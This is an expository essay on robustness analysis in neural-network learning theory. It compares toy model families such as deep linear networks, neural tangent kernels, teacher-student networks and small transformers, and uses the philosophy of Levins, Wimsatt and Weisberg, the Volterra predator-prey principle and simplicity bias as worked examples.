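# Robustness analysis across toy models of neural network learning

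## Toy models of neural network learning and why theorists compare them

Robustness analysis is a way of deciding how far to trust a result from a simplified model. A researcher derives the result, replaces some of the simplifications with others, and checks whether the result still follows. The name comes from the philosophy of science, but theorists of deep learning (the study of neural networks with many layers) use the same strategy, usually without naming it. They work with toy models, in which the network, dataset and training rule are simple enough that they can solve the learning process or control it fully. Nobody can solve the real networks that people use to classify photographs or write text, which train on natural data. Every toy model misdescribes real networks in ways its makers know about, so theorists often believe a result only once it has appeared in several toy models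 that are wrong in different ways. How strongly this agreement supports the result depends on what the models are and where each of them goes wrong.

### What training involves

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. One such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. θ denotes the weights of all the layers.

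Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a training set-up into architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the arrangement of layers. The data are n examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a correct output yᵢ. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the data, and a common choice is the squared error:

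L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

The usual learning rule is gradient descent. The weights start at random values. At each step the computer finds the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Theorists often study the limit as η goes to zero, where the parameters θ follow a smooth path called gradient flow, given by dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

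None of this is out of sight. A researcher can record every weight and every gradient at every step, and Simon and colleagues accordingly blame complexity, rather than opacity, for the lack of a theory. A network with two weights is enough to see the trouble. Let f(x) = abx, let the correct output be sx for some positive s, and scale the inputs so that the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow then gives

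da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  db/dt = a(s − ab)

How fast the weight a changes depends on b, and vice versa, so the training equations are nonlinear even though the network only multiplies its input by a number. The loss is also not convex. The weights (1, s) and (−1, −s) both fit the data perfectly, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is s²/2 and the gradient is zero, so a network that starts there never moves. In a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, the gradient is zero only where the loss is lowest. Real networks also multiply the weights of neighbouring layers, but they apply nonlinear functions in between and train on data that no formula describes.

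The review *Neural networks* (2023) sets as the "gold standard" an exact solution for training and test error over time, at any depth and for data of any structure. Nobody has such a solution, so theorists get exact answers by dropping some of these requirements. Much of what they have tried falls into four families of toy models, and the models in each family share one main simplification.

### Linear models

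The simplest linear model is linear regression, f(x) = w·x, with a single vector of weights. Its loss is convex and its gradient flow is a linear differential equation. Along each independent direction in which the inputs vary, the error shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the variance of the inputs in that direction, and this determines the whole course of training. But the model has no hidden layer, so theorists can't use it to study how internal features form.

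A deep linear network keeps the layers and drops the nonlinear functions:

f(x) = W_L ··· W₂ W₁ x

A deep linear network's weight matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so depth adds nothing to what the network can compute. Depth does change how the network learns, however. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains in its review of the subject that a hidden layer makes the learning problem non-convex and dramatically changes its dynamics, so the deep linear network is a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

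Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of one hidden layer. They took the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs and split it, by the standard technique of singular value decomposition, into modes. A mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs and has a strength s. They then made three assumptions: that training follows gradient flow, that the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and of equal variance), and that the starting weights already line up with the modes. Under these assumptions the modes do not interact, and each follows its own copy of the two-weight equations. If a and b start out equal, the learned strength u = ab obeys

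τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),  with solution  u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value and τ is one over the learning rate. The curve is an S with a long flat beginning. Take s = 1 and u₀ = 0.000001, and measure time in units of τ. At time 4 the network has learned 0.3% of the mode, at time 6.9 about half, and at time 9 more than 98%. A mode with s = 4 reaches its halfway point at time 1.9. A linear model without the hidden layer, on the same whitened data, shows neither the plateau nor the difference in speed: its modes follow u = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), moving fastest at the start and all in step.

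The alignment assumption is fairly harmless, since Saxe and colleagues found that simulations from small random weights stayed close to the formula. The assumption about the inputs is harder to justify, because real data such as photographs are not naturally whitened. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Li and Sompolinsky, 2020) makes no assumption about inputs or targets. It computes the statistical distribution of the weights after learning, in the limit where the layer widths and the training set grow together. This method gives the trained network's test error and the representations in each layer, but not the path that gradient descent takes. The two solutions idealize different aspects of the same architecture, but both keep a linear map from input to output, which no useful real network has.

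### Linearized networks and kernel regression

Theorists can also linearize in the weights and leave the dependence on the input alone. They take a nonlinear network at its starting weights θ₀ and keep only the first-order term of its Taylor expansion:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. This model can represent complicated functions of x, but it responds to its weights as linear regression does. Its training depends on the data through one function of pairs of inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

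K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

K(x, x′) measures how far a small training step on x′ shifts the output at x, and so serves as a measure of similarity between inputs. Under gradient flow on the squared error, the output at any x changes as

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Because K stays fixed, the equation is linear and the error again decays exponentially, fastest along the main components of the kernel. Training ends at the solution of kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts the output for a new input from the training labels and the similarities between inputs. Theorists may also study kernel regression on its own, with any kernel and no network.

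Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) gave theorists a reason to take linearized models seriously as models of networks. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, they proved that when the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, with random starting weights at a standard scale, the network's tangent kernel converges to a fixed function and stays constant during training. A very wide network thus behaves like its own linearization. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued that width matters less than scale. If a network's output is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by a given amount, and the network's gradient hardly changes over so short a distance. They showed that if the output starts at zero, the scaled network and its linearization differ by an amount of order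 1/α over any fixed training time. The argument covers nearly any differentiable model.

Chizat and colleagues called this lazy training and doubted that it explains the success of real networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a widened ResNet (a standard image network) classified 91.0% of test images correctly under ordinary training and 56.7% when forced into the linearized regime. For a second network, VGG-11, the figures were 89.7% and 61.7%. These gaps somewhat overstate the case against lazy training. The linearized networks reached only 55.0% and 61.0% on their training images, which points to an optimization problem as well as poor features, and Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%.

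### Lazy and rich training

Theorists now make a standard distinction between lazy and rich training. In lazy training, a network's internal features barely change while its output changes a great deal, whereas in rich training the features change substantially. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) describes the NTK as the limiting case of lazy training, in which the change in the hidden representation vanishes.

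The network f(x) = abx can train in either the lazy or the rich regime, depending on its starting weights. Its kernel at x = 1 is a² + b². If it starts at a = 100 and b = 0 with target s = 1, training moves b to about 0.01 and leaves a almost unchanged, so the kernel stays at about 10,000 and the linearization is excellent. If it starts at a = b = 0.001 with the same target, both weights must grow a thousandfold, and the kernel grows a millionfold. In larger networks too, the scale of the starting weights and the scale of one layer relative to another do much to determine the regime, according to the literature that *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) surveys. The two labels are coarse. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that features can change in many ways that a single axis from lazy to rich does not separate.

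The difference shows up in both how a network's weights move and what the network learns. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on labels from another network with only three hidden units. In a two-dimensional example, units with small starting weights moved until they pointed in the same directions as those three, while units with large starting weights hardly moved. Training loss fell to near zero in both cases, but in 100 dimensions the error on new inputs grew with the scale of the starting weights.

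### Teacher-student networks

That experiment belongs to the teacher-student family. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights and produces the labels. A second network, the student, trains on them. In the version that Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, analysed, the teacher has M hidden units and N inputs:

y = Σₘ Vₘ g(Wₘ·x / √N) + noise

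Here g is the nonlinear function, Wₘ and Vₘ are the teacher's weights, and each component of x is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The student has the same form, with K hidden units and weights wᵢ and vᵢ, and sees each example once. Because the theorist chose the teacher, the student's error can be defined exactly as the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs over all possible inputs.

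The student may have thousands of weights, but a few numbers suffice to follow it:

Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ/N  and  Rᵢₘ = wᵢ·Wₘ/N

Q records how much the student's units overlap with each other, and R records how much they overlap with the teacher's. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, so the sums across both networks are jointly normal. Their covariances are the overlaps in Q and R, together with the fixed overlaps among the teacher's own units. Any average over inputs, including the test error, therefore depends on the first-layer weights only through these overlaps. With 784 inputs and four hidden units in each network, 26 changing overlaps replace the student's 3,136 first-layer weights.

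In 1995, Saad and Solla, along with other statistical physicists, derived equations for the overlaps by heuristic argument. Goldt and colleagues later proved that, over a fixed training period, the true overlaps differ from the predicted ones by at most a constant divided by √N, where N is the number of inputs, so the equations become exact as N grows. They reproduce a typical course of learning. For a long time, all the student's units overlap about equally with all the teacher's, and the error plateaus. Then each student unit specializes on one teacher unit and the error falls sharply. Theorists are still extending the 1995 model, most recently to very wide networks in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025).

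The pixels of a photograph are not independent normal numbers, and its label does not come from a small network. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the assumption about inputs by giving the teacher and student different, correlated sets of features. Its formula matches learning curves measured on the task of telling odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. However, the student trains only a last layer on top of fixed features, so the model handles more realistic data but loses the specialization of hidden units. The paper also reports cases where the predicted and measured curves differ.

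### Small transformers on artificial data

For language models nobody has comparable equations. These models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text draws information from earlier positions through an operation known as attention, and they train by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A theorist can still simplify what such a network reads. The training problem is to minimize

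−E[ Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ) ]

where p is the probability that the network gives to the next token and the average E runs over texts from a distribution. On natural text that distribution is unknown. In this family the theorist writes it.

The networks range widely in size. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a transformer with one layer, one attention head and four numbers per token. Its training data came from the complete list of strings that a small invented grammar allows. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a GPT-2 network of 124 million parameters, an architecture people have used in practice, and simplified the data instead. They trained it on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, using about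 50 sentence templates for each attribute. Ziming Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, counts both kinds as toys, because machine learning researchers can simplify the network and the data independently.

Researchers who control the training data can answer questions that web text cannot settle. A commercial model that gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted the fact from a biography or met the same question during training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network on everyone's biography, then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on the rest, whose questions it had never seen. Their sequel on knowledge manipulation, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports accuracy above 96.6% when pretraining included five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person, compared with 9.7% when it included only one each. The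 two pretraining sets differed only in the variety of the text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) argues for such designs more generally, because researchers using a natural corpus can measure when a network learns each token but can hardly change the underlying distribution of difficulty while holding everything else fixed.

The weak point is the inference from toy models to real language models. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adopts the same biographies partly on the grounds that small models trained on them store facts much as large models do. That is an empirical claim, and it covers only facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) gives some reason for caution. Models of 163 million parameters did not learn to compare countries by area or GDP from natural text alone. With artificial examples mixed in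 at the right rate, they went through two crude rules of thumb before learning the correct method. With too few examples they never learned the correct method, and as the share of examples grew, the second rule of thumb shrank and finally disappeared. The three stages therefore depended on the mixture that the researchers chose.

### Where each family is false

| Model family | What theorists can work out | Main false assumptions | Training it can show |
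|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models (linear regression and deep linear networks) | For linear regression, the whole path of the weights; for deep linear networks, exact learning curves or the distribution of weights after training | Output linear in the input; in linear regression also no hidden layers; for the exact curves of deep linear networks also whitened inputs, aligned starting weights and gradient flow | Deep linear networks: lazy and rich; linear regression: neither, since it has no hidden features |
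| Linearized networks and kernel regression | Exact predictions throughout training, for any input | Features never change; real networks match only at very large width or output scale | Lazy only |
| Teacher-student networks | Test error over time, from a few overlaps | Normal, unstructured inputs; labels from a small network; for the overlap equations also fresh examples at every step and many more inputs than hidden units | Lazy and rich |
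| Small transformers on artificial data | No formula; repeated runs that change one property of the data | Invented languages or facts, at frequencies the researcher picks; often tiny networks | Lazy and rich |

The last column follows mostly from the scaling argument of Chizat and colleagues, which shows that almost any network can be made to train lazily. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions for deep linear networks across the range from lazy to rich training. Only the linearized family is lazy by construction, so it cannot produce results about how features form.

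Any result from one of these models may owe its existence to an entry in the third column. Goldt and colleagues ran into a clear case. When they trained only the first layer of a sigmoidal student (one whose nonlinear function is S-shaped) on noisy labels, they found that for small learning rates the final error is approximately

(σ²η/2π) (K − M + M/√3)

with σ the size of the noise. Every hidden unit beyond the teacher's number adds the same amount of error, so bigger networks do worse. Practitioners have found repeatedly that bigger networks do no such thing. When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers, the error stayed level or fell as the student grew. The penalty for size came from freezing a layer, a simplification that the classic papers of the 1990s had also made.

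They could find this out because the model can be studied with and without the frozen layer. Nobody can make the same comparison for the larger simplifications, because the unsimplified case is the real network. Existing error bounds do not help much. The bound of order 1/α limits the gap between a network and its linearization when α is large, and the bound of order 1/√N limits the gap between a student network and its equations when the inputs are normally distributed. Neither shows how far an ordinary image classifier is from either model. Simon and colleagues concede that "no unified framework has emerged" even among the nonlinear toy models.

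Comparing a toy model directly with a more realistic network is less conclusive than it seems. Saxe and colleagues trained a nonlinear network on the same task as their linear one and saw similar learning curves, but warned that the similarity was "likely to be problem dependent". Liu reports a stronger criticism that others make of toy models in general, that even when a result carries over to a real network, it may hold there "for entirely different reasons". Without a theory to estimate the error from a false assumption, theorists resort to changing the assumption and deriving the result again.

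## What makes a result robust across models

A physicist who leaves out friction can usually calculate from established theory how much the omission matters. As the philosopher Michael Weisberg observed in *Robustness Analysis* (2005), scientists who study complicated systems such as animal populations have no comparable theory, so they need another way to decide which results of their models to trust. Ecologists faced this problem decades before theorists of deep learning did, and the method Weisberg explains comes from one of them, Richard Levins.

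### Levins on independent lies

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful description of several interacting species might take a hundred simultaneous equations. Nobody could measure all the parameters, solve the equations, or make sense of the solution. Biologists therefore have to simplify, but then they can't be sure whether a result comes from the essentials of a model or from the details of the simplification. Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption and simplify everything else differently. If the models still lead to similar results, the biologist has a robust theorem.

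His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model has only two habitats, and every type of animal has a tolerance curve of the same shape, centred on a different optimum. Another has a continuum of conditions s, which occur with frequency P(s), and a species distributes a fixed total fitness C among them. If conditions change from one generation to the next, growth multiplies over time, so the best distribution W(s) maximizes the average of log W(s). The solution is W(s) = C·P(s), which makes fitness in each condition proportional to how often that condition occurs, so a more variable environment favours a broader niche.

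These two models differ in many ways, but Levins noticed that both calculate the best possible population and ignore genetics, which may prevent a species from reaching it. He therefore added a model of one gene with two versions, in which the rules of inheritance limit which populations can exist. This model led to the same conclusion, provided the habitats differ enough.

Levins also described a result that two models share and that he nevertheless refused to believe. The usual equation for a population x that grows at rate r up to a ceiling K is

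dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

If K fluctuates, this equation implies that a population with a higher r is smaller on average, because a high r speeds up the crash whenever K drops below x. Another biologist had reached the same conclusion from a model of many predators and prey without any ceiling. Levins found that both derivations depended on the speed of the crash, which nobody had meant to include in the definition of r, so the agreement between the models had little to do with biology. He then added a term −px for animals lost to other predators. The population now settles at K(1 − p/r), so a higher r makes it larger. With K = 100 and p = 0.1, it is 50 when r = 0.2 and 80 when r = 0.5. Levins concluded that the theorem was fragile and that nobody could assert it as a biological fact.

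### Wimsatt on illusory robustness

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt treated Levins' method as one of a large family. People trust that an object is there when they can both see and touch it, and scientists trust a measurement more when different instruments agree. In every case, Wimsatt argued, the investigator collects several independent routes to a conclusion, looks for what stays the same across them, works out how far the agreement extends, and explains where and why it breaks down.

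Wimsatt supported the strategy with a calculation from engineering. If m independent routes each fail with probability p, they all fail together with probability p^m, so three routes that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in a thousand. But if the whole risk lies in a single assumption that the three routes share, they fail together one time in ten, and the extra routes add no reliability. He used the term "illusory robustness" for cases where an investigator wrongly presumes, on weak evidence, that the routes are independent.

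The calculation does not carry over directly to toy models because it assumes that each route may be sound. Theorists already know that every toy model contains false assumptions, but they don't know which of these, if any, produces the result.

### The Volterra principle

Weisberg turned these ideas into a procedure and illustrated it with predators and prey. The mathematician Vito Volterra had studied predator-prey populations in the 1920s to explain a change among fish in the Adriatic. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, recounts that predatory fish became more common relative to their prey when fishing diminished during the First World War, and that the ratio shifted back when fishing resumed.

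Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. Volterra's equations, which Alfred Lotka had reached independently, are

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Prey multiply at rate α when there are no predators, and predators die off at rate γ when there are no prey. The numbers β and δ determine how many prey the encounters remove and how many predators they add. Both populations stay constant when each right-hand side is zero, which happens at

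x = γ/δ  and  y = α/β

From any other starting point the two populations cycle around this equilibrium for ever. Their averages over a cycle nevertheless equal the equilibrium values. To see why, divide the prey equation by x:

(1/x) dx/dt = α − βy

The left side is the rate of change of log x. Over a full cycle x returns to its starting value, so the left side averages to zero, and the average of y must be α/β. Dividing the predator equation by y shows in the same way that the average of x is γ/δ.

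Now add a poison that kills both species at rate b:

dx/dt = (α − b)x − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − (γ + b)y

The equations have the same form as before, with α − b in place of α and γ + b in place of γ. As long as b is smaller than α, the averages are therefore

prey: (γ + b)/δ  and  predators: (α − b)/β

The poison harms both species, yet the average number of prey rises. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle. When α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.02, the averages without poison are 20 prey and 10 predators. With b = 0.2, they are 30 prey and 8 predators. Fishing acts like the poison because nets catch both predators and prey, so a wartime drop in b should favour the predators, which matches the statistics.

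A result from these equations alone would not be worth much, because the equations leave out nearly everything about real animals. Weisberg's procedure begins by checking whether other models give the same result. One obvious change is to let prey compete for food, so that their growth slows as they approach a ceiling K:

dx/dt = αx(1 − x/K) − βxy

With K = 100 and the other numbers as before, the equilibrium is 20 prey and 8 predators. With the poison it is 30 prey and 5 predators, so the principle still holds. But the populations now settle down instead of cycling forever, and their starting numbers no longer have a lasting effect on the size of the swings. Weisberg therefore treats endless cycling as not robust.

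The next step is to find the common core, the shared structure that produces the result. In Volterra's formulas, the average number of prey depends only on the predators' rates, γ and δ, and the average number of predators depends only on the prey's rates, α and β. A poison that slows the growth of the prey therefore lowers the average number of predators, and one that kills predators raises the average number of prey. With the ceiling K, the average number of predators also depends on γ, so Weisberg borrows a looser description from an ecology textbook, that the growth rate of the prey *mostly* controls the number of predators and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) later simplified the core to the claim that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators.

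The robust theorem combines the core and the result. Other things equal, if predators and prey affect each other in this way, a general poison will increase the number of prey and decrease the number of predators. This is a conditional claim that isn't about any particular species.

This wording is stronger than some of the evidence for it. Weisberg reports that the poison still raises the ratio of prey to predators in a further model, which limits how much a single predator can eat. But the absolute number of predators at equilibrium can also rise. Suppose each predator catches 1 − e^(−x/10) prey per unit of time and turns half its catch into new predators, with α = 1, γ = 0.4 and K = 100. The equilibrium is 16.1 prey and 16.9 predators, and a poison with b = 0.05 raises both numbers, to 23.0 and 18.4. This does not refute the theorem, because the populations cycle around the equilibrium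 and their averages need not equal it, though it is a reason to state a robust theorem in terms of what the models share.

The theorist then has to interpret the mathematics, deciding for instance that x stands for cod and y for sharks. This can be harder for neural networks. A network that classifies photographs has no teacher, so somebody has to propose what the overlaps in the teacher-student equations correspond to. Finally, the theorist looks for further changes that break the link between core and result, and as far as possible replaces the vague "other things equal" with a list of exceptions.

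A robust theorem does not predict anything by itself. According to Weisberg, applying one to a system requires reasons to think that the common core is present there and that no other cause interferes. He also holds that robustness analysis only identifies robust theorems and that their support comes from elsewhere, a position its critics dispute.

### Three kinds of change

Weisberg and Reisman distinguish kinds of robustness by what the theorist changes. A result has parameter robustness if it holds when the numbers in a model change. The Volterra principle holds for any positive values of α, β, γ and δ, provided b is smaller than α. In networks, width is a natural example of such a number, because a theorist can usually add hidden units without altering the form of the equations. The penalty for size that Goldt and colleagues found holds for any number of surplus hidden units, but it came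 from freezing a layer, so a result can hold at every width and still come from a simplification unrelated to width. Changing the width can also do more than change a number. In the infinite-width limit that Jacot and colleagues studied, a network that could otherwise learn new features can only train lazily.

Some modellers call this kind of check sensitivity analysis. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) note in *Robustness analysis* that many fields use the term more broadly, for the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs, whether or not anything stays the same.

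Structural robustness concerns changes to the factors and mechanisms in a model, such as the ceiling on the prey population. In network learning, a theorist can change the activation function, the nonlinear function between layers. If the student and teacher networks use the ReLU instead of an S-shaped function, the same overlaps still suffice, but the averages over inputs take different values. The theorist then has to derive the learning equations again and check whether the plateau and the later specialization still follow. Some structural changes are much larger. If the new activation function returns its input unchanged, the network becomes a deep linear network, which belongs to another model family.

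Representational robustness concerns the kind of mathematics or simulation used to express a model. Weisberg and Reisman replaced the differential equations with individual-based models, computer simulations in which single animals live and die by rules that involve chance. Similarly, in network learning, a theorist who has derived a plateau followed by a sudden drop in error from the teacher-student equations can train a small transformer on an invented language and look for the same curve. Here there are no equations for overlaps to solve, so the researcher has to measure the curve over many training runs and judge whether it is the same.

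That move changes the architecture, the data and the loss all at once, so if the plateau is missing, the theorist can't tell which change removed it. Changing one assumption at a time is difficult because the assumptions in a solvable model often depend on each other. For example, Saxe and colleagues needed whitened inputs to keep the modes of a deep linear network from interacting. A theorist who drops only that assumption will generally lose the formula and have no exact result to compare.

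### What robustness analysis is not

In robustness analysis, as Levins described it, the theorist replaces one false assumption with another that is no closer to the truth. Normally distributed inputs and inputs set by coin tosses both describe the pixels in a photograph poorly, so a result that follows from both probably doesn't depend on the choice. Making a model more realistic is a different strategy, which philosophers call de-idealization. Loureiro and colleagues did this when they gave their teacher and student networks correlated features, which brought the model closer to real data. If a more realistic model contradicts a cruder one, theorists have a reason to believe the more realistic model, so whether the two agree matters less than how accurate the better one is.

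The literature often mixes the two strategies, and so does the Volterra example. Real prey run short of food, so the model with a ceiling K improves on the original. If the two models had disagreed about the poison, ecologists would have trusted the one with the ceiling. Their agreement therefore does not show that two equally false models give the same result.

Repeating an experiment, such as by training the same small transformer ten times from new random starting weights, shows whether the first outcome was a fluke. But all ten runs share the same invented language, so they can't show whether the language itself produced the result. Wimsatt also lists using different experimental procedures separately from using different models. Two instruments that agree about a real network have both measured it, whereas agreement between two toy models shows only what follows from their assumptions.

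Machine learning researchers also use "robustness" to mean a trained network's resistance to changes in its inputs. An image classifier is robust in this sense if it still recognises a cat after someone has altered a few pixels. Robustness across models is a property of a result rather than of a network. If several different toy models all implied that networks are easily fooled by altered inputs, that result would be robust across models, even though it describes networks that are not robust to changes in their inputs.

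### Do the three kinds belong together?

Houkes and Vaesen (2012), in *Robust!*, object that Weisberg's single procedure hides differences between parameter, structural and representational robustness. Part of their argument is that a robust theorem links a common core to a result, and the theorist is supposed to discover that core. When a theorist varies only the parameter values, all the models share the same equations from the start, so there is usually no core left to discover. The natural conclusion is that, within this family, the result holds for parameter values between p₁ and p₂. For example, the penalty for extra hidden units holds for small learning rates and for students at least as large as the teacher, but these conditions do not identify its cause.

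Houkes and Vaesen argue that agreement within a model family cannot make the family more credible. They give the example of economists who used equations like Volterra's to model competing technologies. Across a range of growth rates and strengths of competition, the simulations showed technologies disappearing at least as fast as new ones arrived. But other models of how technologies spread rely on imitation among buyers, or on old equipment wearing out. If those mechanisms matter, varying the parameters of the competition model will not reveal it. Similarly, showing that a teacher-student result holds for every width and learning rate does not test the assumption that a small network produced the labels.

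They argue that representational robustness cannot provide any support. Once the models no longer share even their basic mathematics, the theorist has no credible family of models to rely on, and agreement could reflect the choice of models. They cite Weisberg and Reisman's response to an early individual-based model that gave the wrong answer. One or both species always died out in that simulation, so there was no coexistence in which the Volterra principle could apply. Weisberg and Reisman kept the principle and added a limit on population size, and the new simulation reproduced it. Ecologists already had evidence for the principle, so reproducing it was a requirement for the simulation.

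This criticism fits some work on neural networks better than the rest. When the penalty for size clashed with what practitioners had already seen, it made sense to blame the toy model. But theorists often derive effects that nobody has yet measured in a real network. If a simulated transformer then fails to show such an effect, they have no prior evidence to justify blaming the simulation, so the failure is a reason to doubt that the effect is general. Houkes and Vaesen's later chapter with Šešelja is also more favourable to representational changes. It grants that models built with different techniques have a stronger intuitive claim to independence, and suggests that comparing them may be most useful when the result fails to carry over, because the failure can expose an assumption that everyone had overlooked.

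They also argue that the three kinds of robustness cannot be added together. A result that holds under changes of parameters but not of structure isn't "half as robust" as one that holds under both, because each check holds fixed something that another varies. For a theorist of learning, this means that testing a hundred widths does not make up for trying only one activation function, and varying either one does not replace a test on a different kind of network.

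## When two models give the same result, tested on the order in which networks learn

A theorist who checks a result across several models has to decide what counts as the same result. In the predator-prey example, the poison left 8 predators in Volterra's model and 5 in the model with a ceiling on the prey. Ecologists still count the two models as agreeing because they compare only the directions of change, and in both models the prey increased and the predators declined.

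Two models agree exactly if they give the same curve or number once their units are matched. They agree coarsely if their outputs differ but both satisfy some weaker statement, such as "the prey increase". Coarse agreement is easier to find but supports less, because only the weaker statement holds under both sets of assumptions. A theorist who finds only coarse agreement and relies on one model's exact output is using a result that the other models contradict.

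The claim that networks learn simple structure before complex structure, often called simplicity bias, is a good test case from learning theory. It is a popular explanation of why networks with enough weights to memorize their training data still do well on new inputs. If training finds simple patterns first and adds complexity only as needed to fit the data, the network will learn general regularities before it memorizes accidental details of the training data. Theorists have derived versions of the claim in several model families, and experimenters have looked for the effect in image classifiers and language models.

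### Strong correlations first

If the starting weights of a deep linear network line up with its modes, each mode behaves like the two-weight network f(x) = abx. By the product rule, the equations for a and b give, for the learned strength u = ab,

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

Saxe and colleagues noted that a² − b² never changes during training, because the equations change a² and b² by equal amounts. Weights that start out equal therefore stay equal, so a² + b² is always 2u, and

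τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The speed of learning is proportional to the remaining error, s − u, and also to u, the amount already learned, which is why the learning curve is an S with a long flat beginning. Setting u = s/2 in the solution gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to s. For example, suppose a strong mode with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1 both start at u₀ = 0.001, and time is measured in units of τ. At time 1.33, the network has learned half of the strong mode but only 1.4% of the weak one. It has learned half of the weak mode at time 3.45, long after it has finished the strong one.

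The network also learns the weak mode abruptly. The mode's strength grows at a rate of 0.002 at the start and 0.5 when it reaches half its final value, 250 times as fast. Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct. With u₀ = 0.000001, the network has learned only 0.014% of the weak mode when it has learned half of the strong one.

### Large kernel eigenvalues first

For all n training inputs at once, the learning equation of kernel regression is

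τ df/dt = −(1/n) K (f − y)

where f lists the outputs, y lists the labels and K holds the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The matrix K/n has eigenvectors, which are patterns across the training inputs that the matrix rescales without changing their shape. The scaling factor of each pattern is its eigenvalue λ. Any list of labels is a sum of such patterns, and the equation treats each pattern separately. If the outputs start at zero, the fraction p that the model has learned of a pattern obeys

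τ dp/dt = λ(1 − p),  with solution  p = 1 − e^(−λt/τ)

The model again learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, but it learns the others at the same time. With λ = 3 and λ = 1, it has learned half of the fast pattern and 21% of the slow one at time 0.23. At time 0.69, it has learned half of the slow pattern but still lacks 12.5% of the fast one. Neither pattern goes through a plateau, since the model learns each one fastest at the beginning.

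The 21% figure depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues. If the ratio is 100 instead of 3, the figure drops to 0.7%, so a kernel model can also learn its patterns at well-separated times. But a kernel model cannot delay the start of learning a pattern. Both models learn the strong component before the weak one, but they differ in whether learning happens in sudden stages.

The equation for u shows where this disagreement comes from. If the weights barely move, a² + b² stays close to its starting value. Calling that value λ gives

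τ du/dt = λ(s − u)

which is the kernel equation. In a deep linear network with small starting weights, the same factor grows along with u. The plateau therefore requires rich training.

### What each model counts as simple

The strength s of a mode measures how strongly a pattern in the inputs correlates with a pattern in the outputs. An eigenvalue λ depends on the inputs and the kernel but not on the labels. Ranking the same components by s and by λ can therefore give opposite orders.

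Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, give formulas for linear models with and without a hidden layer when the inputs are not whitened. If the inputs' directions of variation match the modes, linear regression learns each component at a speed set by d, the variance of the inputs in that direction. Linear regression is kernel regression with the simplest kernel, x·x′, and d corresponds to λ. A linear network with a hidden layer learns each component at a speed set by 2s.

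Suppose there are two independent inputs, one with variance 4 and one with variance 1, and two outputs. One output should equal 0.1 times the high-variance input, and the other should equal the low-variance input. The correlations s are then 0.4 and 1. Linear regression learns half of the high-variance component by time 0.17 and half of the low-variance component by time 0.69. A deep linear network that starts at 0.001 learns half of the high-variance component by time 5.7 and half of the low-variance component by time 3.5. The two models learn the components in opposite orders, so reporting that both learn "the simple part first" would hide this difference.

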